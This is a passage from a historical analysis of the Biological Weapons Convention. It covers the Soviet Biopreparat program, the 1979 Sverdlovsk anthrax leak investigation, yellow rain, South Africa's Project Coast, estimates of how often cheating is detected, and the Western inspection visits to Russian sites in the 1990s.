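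The first volume of the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976) shows why just eleven grams of shellfish toxin alarmed the senators investigating the intelligence agencies that September. Edward Schantz, a scientist who had worked with the toxin for the Defense Department, told the committee that this was roughly a third of all the shellfish toxin ever produced. He also said there was no question that the president's order covered it.

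The toxin had survived because a CIA chemist, Nathan Gordon, moved it from Fort Detrick to an agency storeroom in Washington. Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons* reported that the storeroom already held other toxic substances, which the agency considered exempt because it did not intend them as general weapons of war. Gordon told the Church Committee that nobody had ever told him to destroy the agency's stock. Richard Helms, the CIA's director at the time of the order, called the episode "an aberration". But Helms had also testified that the presidential document requiring the toxin's destruction was too secret to show to lower-level staff, including people who handled biological warfare matters.

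Nobody has shown that the material left at the CIA was part of a plan to keep a weapons program alive, and it would be a mistake to equate it with the Soviet program. It is still a problem for anyone who wants to rely on promises. The president had given the order, the Army had carried it out in public, and the government had told the Senate that nothing remained. All of this was sincere, but the assurance to the Senate was wrong because no one had made an inventory that included the CIA. A foreign government with good sources inside the agency might have concluded that the renunciation was a sham.

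The correction came from inside the country, through a search of the agency's own files and then three days of Senate hearings, less than six months after the Convention took effect. Smithson points out in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that a Soviet weapons scientist, by contrast, could not take a complaint to a reporter, because censors had to approve what newspapers printed, or to a legislator, because the parliament approved whatever the Communist Party had decided.

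### What Moscow built

The Soviet program was already four decades old when Nixon made his announcement. Smithson, who has visited 16 former Soviet bioweapons facilities and interviewed more than a hundred of the scientists, dates its beginning to a secret decree of 1928. Ten years later the defense minister, Kliment Voroshilov, declared publicly that the Red Army was "fully prepared" to use bacteriological weapons if an enemy used them first. The Soviets were encouraged to do more when they captured members of Japan's wartime germ warfare unit and then learned that the Americans, British and Canadians had worked on such weapons together.

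By the late 1960s Soviet commanders, like American ones, had concluded that nuclear weapons made biological weapons less important. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist with connections in the Kremlin and the armed forces, changed their minds with a paper arguing that weapons work needed the latest biotechnology. In 1971, the year Soviet diplomats presented their draft treaty in Geneva, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers issued a classified decree that launched the modern program. In 1972, when the Soviet Union signed the Convention, the government set up a secret interagency council to supervise the work. In 1973 it founded Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation, to carry out the council's decisions.

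Biopreparat officially reported to the ministry for the medical and microbiological industries, and many of its nearly 40 facilities did make medicines and veterinary products, some for export. But it was funded by the Ministry of Defense, whose 15th Directorate supervised the work and also ran about a dozen military institutes. The military had an open-air test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. Five institutes of the Academy of Sciences did research for the program. The agriculture ministry worked on diseases of crops and livestock, and the health ministry's anti-plague institutes looked for useful pathogens. The Ministry of Trade bought equipment abroad under false pretences, and the KGB, the security service, guarded the sites and spied on the staff.

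The program also hid its purpose from many of its own employees. New scientists accepted what looked like ordinary research jobs and found they could not discuss their work with colleagues next door. Managers moved those they trusted to a second level of secrecy and told them they were helping to defend the country against an aggressive American program. At a third level they learned that the work was offensive, and at a fourth they learned about particular weapons. One scientist vomited within minutes of being told the truth. Many objected privately but thought leaving would be dangerous.

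Smithson estimates that the program employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 facilities. About 30,000 worked for Biopreparat, 15,000 for the 15th Directorate and 10,000 for the agriculture ministry, which leaves roughly 10,000 elsewhere. The total may count some people twice, because Smithson also says that the 15th Directorate supplied most of Biopreparat's staff. It is also unclear how many were guards, clerks or workers on genuine medicines. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat and one of Smithson's main sources, gave a total of about 60,000. The two figures are close partly because they come from the same small group of insiders, and few people in the program saw more than their own part of it.

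Alibek described plants that could have produced thousands of tons of anthrax a year after an order to mobilise for war. That capacity is weak evidence of how much was in storage at any time. Because biological agents decay, a state that expects warning of a war has good reason to keep its factories ready and its stocks small. The tonnage in storage is therefore a poor measure of this kind of arsenal, and a plant that makes animal vaccine in peacetime may be the most important part of it.

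The Soviet program continued after the worst years of the Cold War. According to Smithson, Mikhail Gorbachev approved a five-year plan in early 1987 that would cost about a billion dollars and included new agents, two production facilities and more capacity to make smallpox. That same year, he signed the missile treaty that opened Soviet factories to American inspectors. The account of the 1987 plan relies on insiders, chiefly Alibek, so some caution is reasonable.

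The evidence that Gorbachev knew about the program is firmer for later years. Vitaly Kataev, who dealt with the defense industry for the Central Committee, kept papers that are now at the Hoover Institution. They include a memorandum on biological weapons that Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, addressed to Gorbachev in May 1990, after the first senior scientist had defected and Western ambassadors had complained. The papers are valuable because officials wrote them for one another, with no foreign audience in mind. They may still be inaccurate, since officials who had run an illegal program had reason to make it sound smaller and closer to its end than it was.

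Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, acknowledged the program in 1992 and ordered an end to it. Samore, among others, doubts that Russian officials fully complied. Western teams visited several Biopreparat sites in the early 1990s, but the main military laboratories, at Kirov, Sergiev Posad and Yekaterinburg, have stayed closed to foreign inspectors. Outsiders therefore do not know how much agent the military held, when it destroyed its stocks, or which cultures and designs it kept. They know most about the half of the program that was meant to look civilian, because its scientists later travelled, gave interviews and needed foreign money.

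### Why the Soviet Union broke its promise

If Soviet leaders built germ weapons only because they thought the Americans were still building them, better reassurance might have stopped them. If they saw an advantage in having weapons the Americans had given up, reassurance would have made that advantage look more certain. The evidence fits the second account better but does not rule out the first.

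Some people in the Soviet program certainly believed that the Americans were cheating. They were taught this at the second level of secrecy, and managers urged them to make better weapons than America's. Soviet officials were used to public statements that often differed from secret practice, and they may have assumed the same of Washington. A determined sceptic could also point to the secret American permission for research on offensive aspects and, after 1975, to the CIA's toxin. But the story of an aggressive American program was also a recruiting tool, and the same managers told more trusted staff that the work was offensive. What junior scientists heard is therefore weak evidence of what the Politburo thought.

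American intelligence may have deliberately encouraged Soviet suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and historian of the Cold War, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to pass false reports to Soviet intelligence, including claims that the United States was secretly continuing its germ weapons work after Nixon had renounced it. Such deceptions were usually meant to make Soviet scientists waste money on fruitless research. If Garthoff is right, the FBI gave the Soviets reason to doubt Nixon's honest promise.

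Leitenberg and Zilinskas give the deception a chapter of its own. The dates are a reason not to give it too much weight, though it appeals to historians because it would turn a story of Soviet bad faith into one of mutual misunderstanding. The Soviet Union had been working on germ weapons since 1928, and false reports from around 1970 do not explain why Gorbachev approved new production plants in 1987. Ovchinnikov's argument was about what new biology made possible, and it would have been just as persuasive if every American laboratory had closed. The reports might still have helped advocates of the program win an argument in 1971, when they needed money and high-level approval. Only the papers that Soviet leaders read before signing that decree could settle this, and those are not public.

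The deception was reckless even if it changed nothing, because it undermined the government's own claim of restraint. In the first game described earlier, a state's choice depends on its confidence in its rival, so a few planted reports of cheating could be enough to tip it into racing.

Yuri Kalinin, the director of Biopreparat, thought germ weapons offered a surprise advantage at a tiny fraction of the cost of other weapons, an explanation that does not involve fear. An official defending a budget would say that, and it is hard to know how many generals agreed, since commanders had been losing interest a few years before. But his explanation does describe the second game, in which a state does best by racing in secret while its rival complies.

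The program's growth probably owed more to the interests of the institutions involved than to strategy. Soviet biology had suffered for decades under Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and used the secret police against opponents. For a scientist like Ovchinnikov, military money was a way to rebuild the field. Once Biopreparat existed, its scientists received good pay, access to better shops, holidays and awards, and several ministries gained budgets and buildings. Nobody inside had much to gain by asking whether the weapons were useful, and secrecy kept out others who might have asked, including diplomats, economists and most of the armed forces.

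The low risk of being caught made all of this easier. Germ weapons plants look like other buildings from above, the Soviet Union held a veto in the Security Council, and no high-level insider defected until 1989. An anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 raised suspicions abroad but did not stop the work. Weak detection cannot have been the motive, because it applied to every member of the treaty, and most members with the scientific skill to cheat did not. Weak detection explains how a program begun for other reasons could continue for two decades after the Soviet Union signed the treaty, with few diplomatic consequences.

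### Whether American restraint made a difference

The American renunciation could have caused the Soviet expansion. The Soviet decree of 1971 came less than two years after Nixon's announcement, and a Soviet planner could have reasoned that a field the Americans had left was a good one to enter, but there is no direct evidence that anyone did. The earlier history also makes it doubtful that American behaviour was decisive in either direction. The Soviet program grew in the 1940s, when Moscow learned that the Western allies had such weapons. It lost favour in the 1960s, while the Americans still had theirs, and grew again after the Americans gave them up. Britain's exit in 1956 had no visible effect on the Soviet program.

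If the United States had kept its arsenal, Moscow would have had a better excuse to follow Ovchinnikov's advice and at least as much reason to. An American program might have made the Soviet one bigger. It could hardly have deterred the Soviets, because nuclear weapons already provided whatever deterrence there was. It is also too strong to say that the American renunciation "permitted" the Soviet program, if that means the Americans gave up something that would have stopped it.

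The treaty, as distinct from the renunciation, seems to have influenced the form of the program. Biopreparat was created the year after signature, when the Soviet Union had more need of a civilian front because it had just promised not to make germ weapons. Concealment made the work less efficient, since scientists could not talk to the laboratory next door and plants that had to produce real medicines had less capacity for weapons work. The ban may therefore have slowed and distorted the Soviet effort somewhat, though no one can say by how much.

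It is hard to identify anything the Soviet Union gained from the program. It never used the weapons against another state. A secret arsenal also cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it, and as late as May 1990 Meselson told Congress that, to his knowledge, no nation had a stockpile of biological weapons. The arsenal would have had military value only in a general war, as an addition to thousands of nuclear warheads. The program used scarce money and much of the country's best biological talent, exposed Soviet citizens to accidents, and left the successor state with an embarrassing secret and an obligation to prove a negative.

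The United States lost very little by giving up the weapons. Its own officials could not find a use for the arsenal, and it saved the money for replacing it. The risk came from believing that others had done the same. If the Soviet Union had attacked, American doctors would have faced agents they were not expecting, and a stock of tularemia would not have helped them treat patients. Vaccines, sensors and better intelligence would have helped, and the renunciation allowed all of them. But the advisers who recommended keeping only defensive research in 1969 expected it to need only "a very limited program", even though they admitted they could not see the threat it was meant to defend against.

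## How covert programs came to light

In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million now called Yekaterinburg, began to fall ill with anthrax. They had fever and breathing trouble, and most of those who died did so within a few days. The city had a military microbiology facility known as Compound 19, and the Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for four years. Foreign governments heard the first rumours of the outbreak six months later, and they and their scientists took more than a decade to agree on its cause. The outbreak was the best chance outsiders had to detect the Soviet program until an insider defected in 1989.

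### Tainted meat or a leak

The first report abroad was a short item in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt in October 1979, which mentioned only a germ accident and thousands of deaths. That month the CIA heard similar rumors from an emigrant, with a toll of 40 to 60, and considered a weapons accident one possible explanation, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents. Fuller accounts appeared early in 1980, and American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted communications from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and signs that the defense minister, Dmitri Ustinov, had visited the city. The United States had probably held some of this evidence for most of a year before anyone saw its importance.

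In a March 1980 paper, now published by the State Department as *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, a committee of American weapons analysts thought the number of victims pointed to more anthrax than any protective or peaceful work would need. They saw a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons program. The State Department's representatives agreed that weapons stocks were involved but found too little evidence of current production. Because the treaty allows stocks for peaceful work, the case for a violation depended heavily on how much anthrax was involved, which nobody abroad had measured.

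Soviet officials said people had eaten contaminated meat. In March 1980 the state news agency, Tass, published a reply titled "A Germ of Lying", which accused Washington of looking for an excuse to speed up the arms race. The meat story was hard to refute because parts of it were true. Anthrax had circulated in the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution, sheep and cattle had died of it south of the city in April 1979, and posters had warned residents about uninspected meat. Moscow also refused to let foreign investigators in.

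The timing of the deaths confused the Americans too. People went on dying for almost two months, but doctors at the time believed that inhaled anthrax causes symptoms within about six days. The analysts therefore proposed that a cloud of spores had killed the early victims and that meat from cattle infected by the cloud had killed the later ones.

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biochemist, to review the Sverdlovsk case. He noticed that the reports, mostly second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors, contained no sign of the intestinal anthrax that bad meat should cause, and he began to doubt the sources. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk that April had seen nothing unusual. Other scientists pointed out that even a real leak could have come from lawful defensive research.

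Meselson kept asking the Soviet government for access. He met Soviet physicians in Moscow in 1986, and in 1988 he arranged for some of them to present their findings in the United States. They described 96 cases and 64 deaths, and attributed every death to intestinal anthrax. Meselson called the explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about the disease, and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it. The State Department had already complained that he was not asking his hosts tough questions.

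The analysts were right about the cause but wrong about many of the details. Early reports put the accident in May and described an explosion, and some estimates of the dead reached 2,000. The CIA believed that soldiers had handled the emergency almost alone, although doctors, local fire brigades and factory volunteers had done most of the work. Sceptics had good reason to find the American account inconsistent, but they were too willing to trust the Soviet account, which they could not check either.

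### What the wind records proved

Meselson's team reached the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and returned in August 1993. Local officials told them that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. They worked instead from a government list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate the families, and from gravestones, hospital lists, interviews with relatives and the notes of pathologists who had done 42 autopsies. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported their first finding, based on the autopsies, that the victims had inhaled the spores.

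Finding the source of the Sverdlovsk outbreak took longer. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) confirmed 66 deaths and 11 survivors. For 66 of these 77 victims, they knew both home and workplace, and they mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Sixty of them had worked, lived or attended classes in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.

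Five men who neither lived nor worked in that part of the city had attended army reserve classes there. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the first known victim fell ill on 4 April. According to readings from the city's airport, the only day from 2 to 4 April when the wind blew along the strip was 2 April, from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. It came from that direction less than 2% of the time during the rest of the month. Livestock had also died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

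Establishing the date of exposure also explained the late deaths. If everyone breathed in the spores on 2 April, the longest incubation period among the fatal cases was 43 days. Experiments on monkeys in the 1950s had already shown that spores could survive in the lungs for weeks, but the analysts who added infected meat to their theory had overlooked those experiments.

Meselson called the result "definitive proof" in The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. The study proved where and on what day the spores escaped, but it could not show what the laboratory had been doing or why they escaped. Insiders later said that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter in a vent.

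The study also left the amount released in dispute. Meselson and colleagues calculated it from the share of workers who died at a ceramics factory downwind. The release could have been a few milligrams if some people are so susceptible that a few spores can kill them, or closer to a gram if everyone is about equally susceptible. The Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated up to 10 kilograms in 1986, and William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons program, said that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figures. Smithson gives about 100 grams. The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of more than a million. A gram could have come from vaccine research, so a reader who trusted only the epidemiology could still have believed in 1994 that the Soviet Union had obeyed the treaty.

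"The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979" appeared fifteen and a half years after the leak, five years after the first defection, and two years after President Boris Yeltsin had said that the military was to blame. By then few governments needed persuading that the military was responsible. The study's method was excellent, but investigators could use it only because the spores had killed people and a change of government had let them in.

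### What satellites could see

Foreign intelligence services had long known that Compound 19 existed, but they had trouble finding out what people did inside it. In Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, Meselson recalls that German intelligence had identified a military microbiology laboratory in Sverdlovsk during the Second World War.

Photographs also left analysts unsure about Vozrozhdeniye Island, the Soviet program's open-air test site. Captured German files identified it as a bioweapons range, and aerial photographs from 1957 showed military security and buildings consistent with one. In 1965 American analysts still declined to call it a germ weapons range because the test grids looked small, the airstrip was basic and the layout did not resemble American proving grounds. The plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan held ten 20,000-litre fermenters, each four storeys high. Smithson notes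 that an analyst could have identified the plant's storage bunkers from photographs, but not the weapons factory inside its buildings.

Satellites were better at spotting disruption than normal operation. The trucks and roadblocks they recorded in 1979 were there only because a plant had leaked. Intercepted messages helped to confirm an emergency but did not reveal what the laboratory was for.

Analysts filled the gaps with assumptions, often based on American practice. The CIA's *Enigma of Soviet BW*, written while the United States still had its own germ weapons, described analysts relying on speculation and analogy, and assuming that a large American effort had probably led to a Soviet one. By the 1980s, many British and American officials assumed that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones, since their own governments did not. The earlier assumption led analysts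 to conclude correctly that the Soviet Union had a program, and the later one led officials to doubt it, with little direct evidence in either case.

Some analysts did better, working out during the 1980s from Soviet scientific papers and other sources that at least seven military sites were involved, that a secret council supervised the work, and that Soviet scientists were trying to engineer new pathogens. All of this was true, though the program was even larger. But the analysts struggled to convince their own government. Doug MacEachin, who ran arms control at the CIA, said that such estimates never had much credibility because they "went beyond the evidence too many times".

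### What the defectors changed

Vladimir Pasechnik directed an institute in Leningrad that belonged to Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian half of the Soviet program. In October 1989, while visiting France, he asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. He told his British debriefers that Biopreparat was a cover for weapons work and that its scientists were altering pathogens to make them more dangerous.

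Pasechnik's account was a different kind of evidence because the Convention makes legality depend on purpose, which a director can describe but a photograph cannot show. It also overturned the assumption that nuclear powers had no use for biological weapons. Christopher Davis, who had joined Britain's defense intelligence staff in 1987, recalls in FRONTLINE's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that officials already had considerable worries about Soviet compliance, which others had played down.

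Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, left for the United States in 1992. Unlike Pasechnik, who had run one institute, Alibek had seen the whole system and could describe its production capacity, delivery by missile and aircraft, and plans for using the weapons in war. His first American debriefers were slow to believe him. Smithson recounts that an army scientist dismissed his description of germs engineered to resist medicines as "sheer fantasy", and that officials began to take him seriously only when a former American weapons scientist joined the sessions. Intelligence officials did not question Serguei Popov, who had done some of that engineering, until eight years after he arrived in America.

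A defector's evidence also has weaknesses. Alibek says in *Biohazard* that the Soviet Union stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox, but the CIA and the Defense Department thought he exaggerated the amounts. An insider who depends on a foreign government for safety and income has a reason to keep that government interested. Relying on a single insider is dangerous. Before the 2003 war, Washington relied on an Iraqi informant who had invented mobile germ laboratories. The case against the Soviet Union was much stronger because Pasechnik, Alibek, the first foreign visitors and finally the Russian government agreed on its main points.

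The public found out later than governments did. Britain kept Pasechnik's identity secret, and The Spectator (1993) named him only that January, more than three years after he defected.

### A program found after it ended

South Africa joined the Convention in 1975. In 1981, under apartheid, its military began a secret chemical and biological weapons program called Project Coast, led by an army doctor, Wouter Basson. It worked through front companies, including Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, which cultured dangerous bacteria and prepared poisons for assassins, such as cigarettes laced with anthrax. The program was far smaller than the Soviet one and aimed mainly at the government's opponents, so it needed no large factories or missiles that a satellite might see.

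The government began to close the project in 1993, as apartheid was ending. By 1994 Britain and the United States knew enough to protest privately. Most of the public evidence emerged by accident in January 1997, when police arrested Basson on drug charges and found trunks of project documents. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which the new government had set up to investigate apartheid's crimes, questioned the scientists in public hearings in 1998.

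The table lists the cases together. "Conclusive" means evidence strong enough that informed outsiders no longer seriously disputed the main facts. Whether evidence meets that standard is a matter of judgment.

| Case | Start | First suspicion abroad | Conclusive evidence | Source | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet program | 1973, when Biopreparat was founded | 1979–80 for the modern program | 1989 for governments, 1992 for the public | Pasechnik, then Alibek and Yeltsin | 16 years, or 19 for the public |
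| Sverdlovsk leak | April 1979 | October 1979 | 1992–94 | Russian admission, autopsies, case map and wind data | 13–15 years |
| Iraq | 1983, when work restarted | Late 1980s | 1995 | UN inspectors | 12 years |
| South Africa | 1981 | By 1994 at the latest | 1997–98 | Seized documents and public hearings | 16–17 years |

If the chance of exposure had been the same every year, the simplest estimate from the Soviet delay would be one in sixteen, or about 6% a year. That is above the 3% needed to deter a cheat in the simplest version of the earlier payoff model, but far below the 33% needed when a cheat can win a decisive prize by staying hidden for three years.

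A single case is weak evidence of the true annual rate of exposure. If the chance of exposure were 20% each year, about one program in 28 would stay secret for its first 15 years. If it were 1%, about one in seven would be exposed within 16 years. A delay of 16 years is therefore compatible with anything from very poor to fairly good detection, though it suggests that the rate was below 33%.

The estimate also depends on what counts as detection. If detection is dated to 1980, when American analysts became confident, the rate doubles to about 14%. The chance of detection was not constant, either. Biopreparat let only a few trusted scientists travel, and one of them went to Paris in the autumn when communist governments were collapsing across Eastern Europe.

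Including the other programs lowers the figure. The three programs ran for about 36 years in total, counting Iraq's only up to the 1991 Gulf War and South Africa's only up to its closure. Outsiders obtained conclusive evidence of one of them while it was running, a rate of roughly 3% a year. This estimate still rests on a single detection and leaves out any program that nobody has found.

### Yellow rain

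The US government was right about Sverdlovsk, but during the same period it made its worst mistake about Soviet germ weapons. In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using trichothecenes, poisons made by fungi, in Southeast Asia. Refugees from Laos, many of them Hmong villagers who had fought on the American side, described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill. A laboratory in Minnesota found the toxins on a leaf and twig from Cambodia. In February 1982 the CIA told policymakers that Soviet-made toxins best explained all the evidence and that thousands of people had died since at least 1976.

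Other laboratories examined more samples and mostly failed to find the toxins. But the yellow spots contained a lot of pollen, and many of the grains were hollow, as if digested. Meselson and the entomologist Thomas Seeley proposed that the spots were bee droppings. Wild honeybees in the region leave their nests in swarms to defecate, usually too high for people below to notice them. In 1984 the two men were caught in such a shower in Thailand. When American officials interviewed refugees again, they found that much of the testimony was second-hand or inconsistent.

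Most scientists accept that the yellow spots came from bees. That does not explain why people fell ill, and a few researchers who have reread the medical and refugee reports still think a chemical attack took place. The American government has never formally withdrawn the accusation. Disease, ordinary munitions or riot-control agents might account for some of the illness, but after forty years nobody is likely to settle the matter. The public evidence for a Soviet toxin weapon was never strong enough to support Haig's accusation.

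The yellow rain accusation damaged later ones. According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, many allies concluded that they could not trust the United States to get its evidence right, and they were still sceptical when Washington made claims about Iran and Sudan in the 1990s. Wampler and Blanton suggest that the weakness of the yellow rain case also reinforced Meselson's doubts about Sverdlovsk, since both charges came from the same intelligence agencies. Much of the evidence was secret, and an outsider in 1985 had no reliable way of knowing that the Sverdlovsk charge was right and the yellow rain charge probably wrong.

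Roberts adds that allies may have found it easier to dispute American evidence than to act on it. False alarms give them a respectable reason to dispute it. They also help a state that is cheating, which can point to the discredited accusation when someone makes a well-founded one.

### After detection, what?

Fred Iklé had asked two decades earlier what governments would do with good evidence, first in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), written for the RAND Corporation, and then in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961). Arms control experts were debating how to detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé argued that even excellent detection would not deter a government that expected to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

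Iklé argued that world opinion would do little against a violator because people forget. The injured country might avoid a quarrel to protect policies that mattered more to it. It might also rebuild the weapons it had given up, but this would only put both sides where they would have been without an agreement, so a cheat would risk very little. Iklé summarised the cheat's reasoning as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The penalty therefore had to leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. That meant more military spending and a greater risk of confrontation, which voters in a democracy would have to accept in peacetime.

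The years 1989 to 1992 are a good test, because Britain and the United States had about the best evidence they could hope for. Pasechnik reached London in October 1989. In early December President George H. W. Bush met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta but did not mention the germ program. They had Germany's future to discuss, and Gorbachev was losing power at home. On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest in private. Later that week Secretary of State James Baker gave Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze a short paper on what Washington knew. Bush discussed the matter with Gorbachev at Camp David in June, and Baker handed over another paper in July. Shevardnadze answered in August, "We have no biological weapons."

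*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) reconstructs the Soviet side from Vitaly Kataev's papers. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information. The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict every previous Soviet denial, and the next day the ministry withdrew its wording. The threat of exposure had therefore given some Soviet officials a reason to argue for openness, but they lost the argument and could not point to any penalty for continuing to lie.

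Under this pressure, the Politburo agreed to let in foreign visitors, but only to sites where staff had cleaned up and rehearsed for the visits. According to Smithson, Gorbachev stipulated in a separate document that weapons work should resume afterward. After the 1979 leak, Moscow had similarly stopped making anthrax at Sverdlovsk but built the larger plant at Stepnogorsk to replace it.

Events followed Iklé's forecast at almost every step. London and Washington had more important business with Moscow, so they kept the matter quiet and world opinion played no part. They also could not restore the previous balance, because they did not want to rebuild germ weapons and the treaty forbade it. Nobody imposed a serious penalty. The offensive program lost its official backing only after the Soviet state collapsed and Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak,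 took over. Roberts, reviewing four decades, found few cases in which a violator returned to compliance without a change of regime.

The decision to press Gorbachev privately was defensible. He was withdrawing from Eastern Europe and negotiating cuts in nuclear arms, which threatened the West far more than anthrax did, and a public scandal might have helped the generals who wanted to remove him. Private pressure also led to visits, which left the visitors more suspicious than before. But a government watching this episode could conclude that even a large, proven violation of the Convention brings only private pressure if the violator is important enough in other ways.

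Iklé also listed ways a violator might escape punishment, such as obstructing inspectors, blaming the other side or accusing it of inventing the evidence. In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues, Amanda Moodie Muldowney says that Russia has used every tactic on the list over the past decade. In 2022, Russia unsuccessfully took a complaint about American and Ukrainian laboratories to the Security Council under Article VI. The public also forgot, as Iklé had predicted. Within months of Yeltsin's admission, Russian diplomats were again blaming the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat.

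### How many members have cheated

The known violators of the Convention are the Soviet Union, South Africa and, with a qualification, Iraq. Iraq signed it in 1972 but made its weapons before ratifying it in 1991. It then hid what remained of the program while a full member.

According to Portside's *50-Year-Old Bioweapons Treaty Is Dangerously Flawed, Researchers Say*, the State Department reported in April 2024 that Russia and North Korea had offensive programs, and expressed concern about research in China and Iran. In its 2025 assessment, the department said that Russia was "extensively modernizing" laboratories inherited from the Soviet program. Counting Russia and the Soviet Union as one, four of the 189 members have had proven or officially alleged programs, or six if China and Iran are included. That is 2% to 3% of members.

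Outsiders cannot check the recent claims. Andrew Weber, who ran American programs to dismantle Soviet weapons sites, says the public report reflects only a small part of the secret intelligence, and he may be right. But the public was also asked to trust secret intelligence about yellow rain. Satellite images of Sergiev Posad, one of the old military laboratories, show extensive construction, including a high-containment laboratory. Russia says the work is for defense. The images cannot settle what the buildings are for, and neither could the 1957 photographs of Vozrozhdeniye Island.

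Portside's article credits the treaty with closing more than 20 offensive programs since 1975. That is hard to reconcile with the count of 23 states that ever had or probably had such a program, since most of them gave it up before joining. The treaty may have helped keep those programs closed, but that effect is harder to measure.

The number of known violators is a minimum, and detection rates can be used to estimate roughly how many are missing. Suppose a secret program lasts ten years. If outsiders have a 6% chance of finding it each year, they will find it 46% of the time before it ends, so three known cases would imply six or seven in all. At 3% a year they would find only about a quarter of programs, and the same three cases would imply eleven or twelve. At 20% they would miss only one in nine. These figures are illustrative, because programs differ greatly in size and some come to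 light after they close, as South Africa's did. A small program that ended quietly, in a country whose government never fell, could have left no trace.

Adding suspected cases to correct for this creates the opposite error, because 18 of the 44 states suspected of having a program since 1915 probably never had one.

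## What inspectors found in Russia and Iraq

In the 1990s, foreign inspectors entered biological weapons facilities in two countries whose governments were lying about them. The Soviet Union, and then Russia, let British and American teams in by agreement and could turn them away. In Iraq, the UN Security Council made inspections a condition of the ceasefire after the country lost the Gulf War. These two cases are the best test so far of whether anyone can verify a ban on biological weapons, but routine inspections would be harder because these inspectors arrived with strong suspicions.

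### The visits to Biopreparat

In 1990, under British and American pressure, Mikhail Gorbachev invited the two governments to visit Biopreparat sites. *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) is a first-hand account by David Kelly, a British microbiologist who went on every visit by either side. Before a team could travel, diplomats had to settle how long it would stay, what it could record, what counted as part of a site and which vaccinations the visitors needed. They also had to agree on the sites in advance, which gave Soviet staff time to clean up.

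In January 1991 the visitors saw four institutes that Pasechnik had known well. At Obolensk, officials kept them out of the plague laboratories and the chambers for testing airborne germs, citing quarantine rules that Kelly calls spurious. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. The admission was serious because an international arrangement confined the smallpox virus to one laboratory in Moscow and one in Atlanta. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said that chambers built for explosive tests served agricultural projects and that sealed milling machines were for grinding salt.

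None of this was proof, because scientists developing a plague vaccine may also need to expose animals to airborne germs. The visitors distrusted the explanations largely because Pasechnik had already told them what the rooms were for. Kelly concedes that the visits never produced a "smoking gun", but what the teams saw at each site matched Pasechnik's account, which gave them reason to believe him about other sites. Ken Alibek, who had been on the Soviet side during these visits, confirmed the deception after he defected.

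### Return visits and counter-accusations

Gorbachev's invitation had asked for nothing in return, but by late 1990 Soviet negotiators expected to visit American sites too. Kelly thinks the reasons were partly domestic, because the directors of secret institutes could accept foreign visitors more easily if the visits were mutual. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites, three of which had contributed to the offensive program that Nixon ended. The team saw derelict weapons-filling lines and decaying bunkers at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, partly dismantled test chambers at Fort Detrick, and working outdoor test grids at Dugway in Utah. The Americans had used the grids for defensive work during the Gulf War. The Soviets then claimed that the United States had a mothballed weapons capability.

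The claim was weak, because the filling lines were more than twenty years old and Washington had never denied having had them. But it relied on the same kind of evidence as the Western case, equipment that could serve a weapons program. Someone with only the two sets of visit reports, and no defectors, would have had to compare the age of the equipment and the plausibility of each side's explanations. Kelly regrets that London and Washington did not negotiate harder against return visits, though he also thinks the visits kept the process going.

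In September 1992, after Boris Yeltsin's admission, Britain, the United States and Russia issued a joint statement known as the Trilateral Agreement. Russia said that it had stopped offensive research and would accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as visitors respected commercial secrets. The agreement also set up working groups on converting factories, exchanging scientists and other matters, but only the visits took place. Russia began with an official inquiry into the institute in St Petersburg, formerly Leningrad. American and British observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian academics in charge watched, and the academics found nothing wrong.

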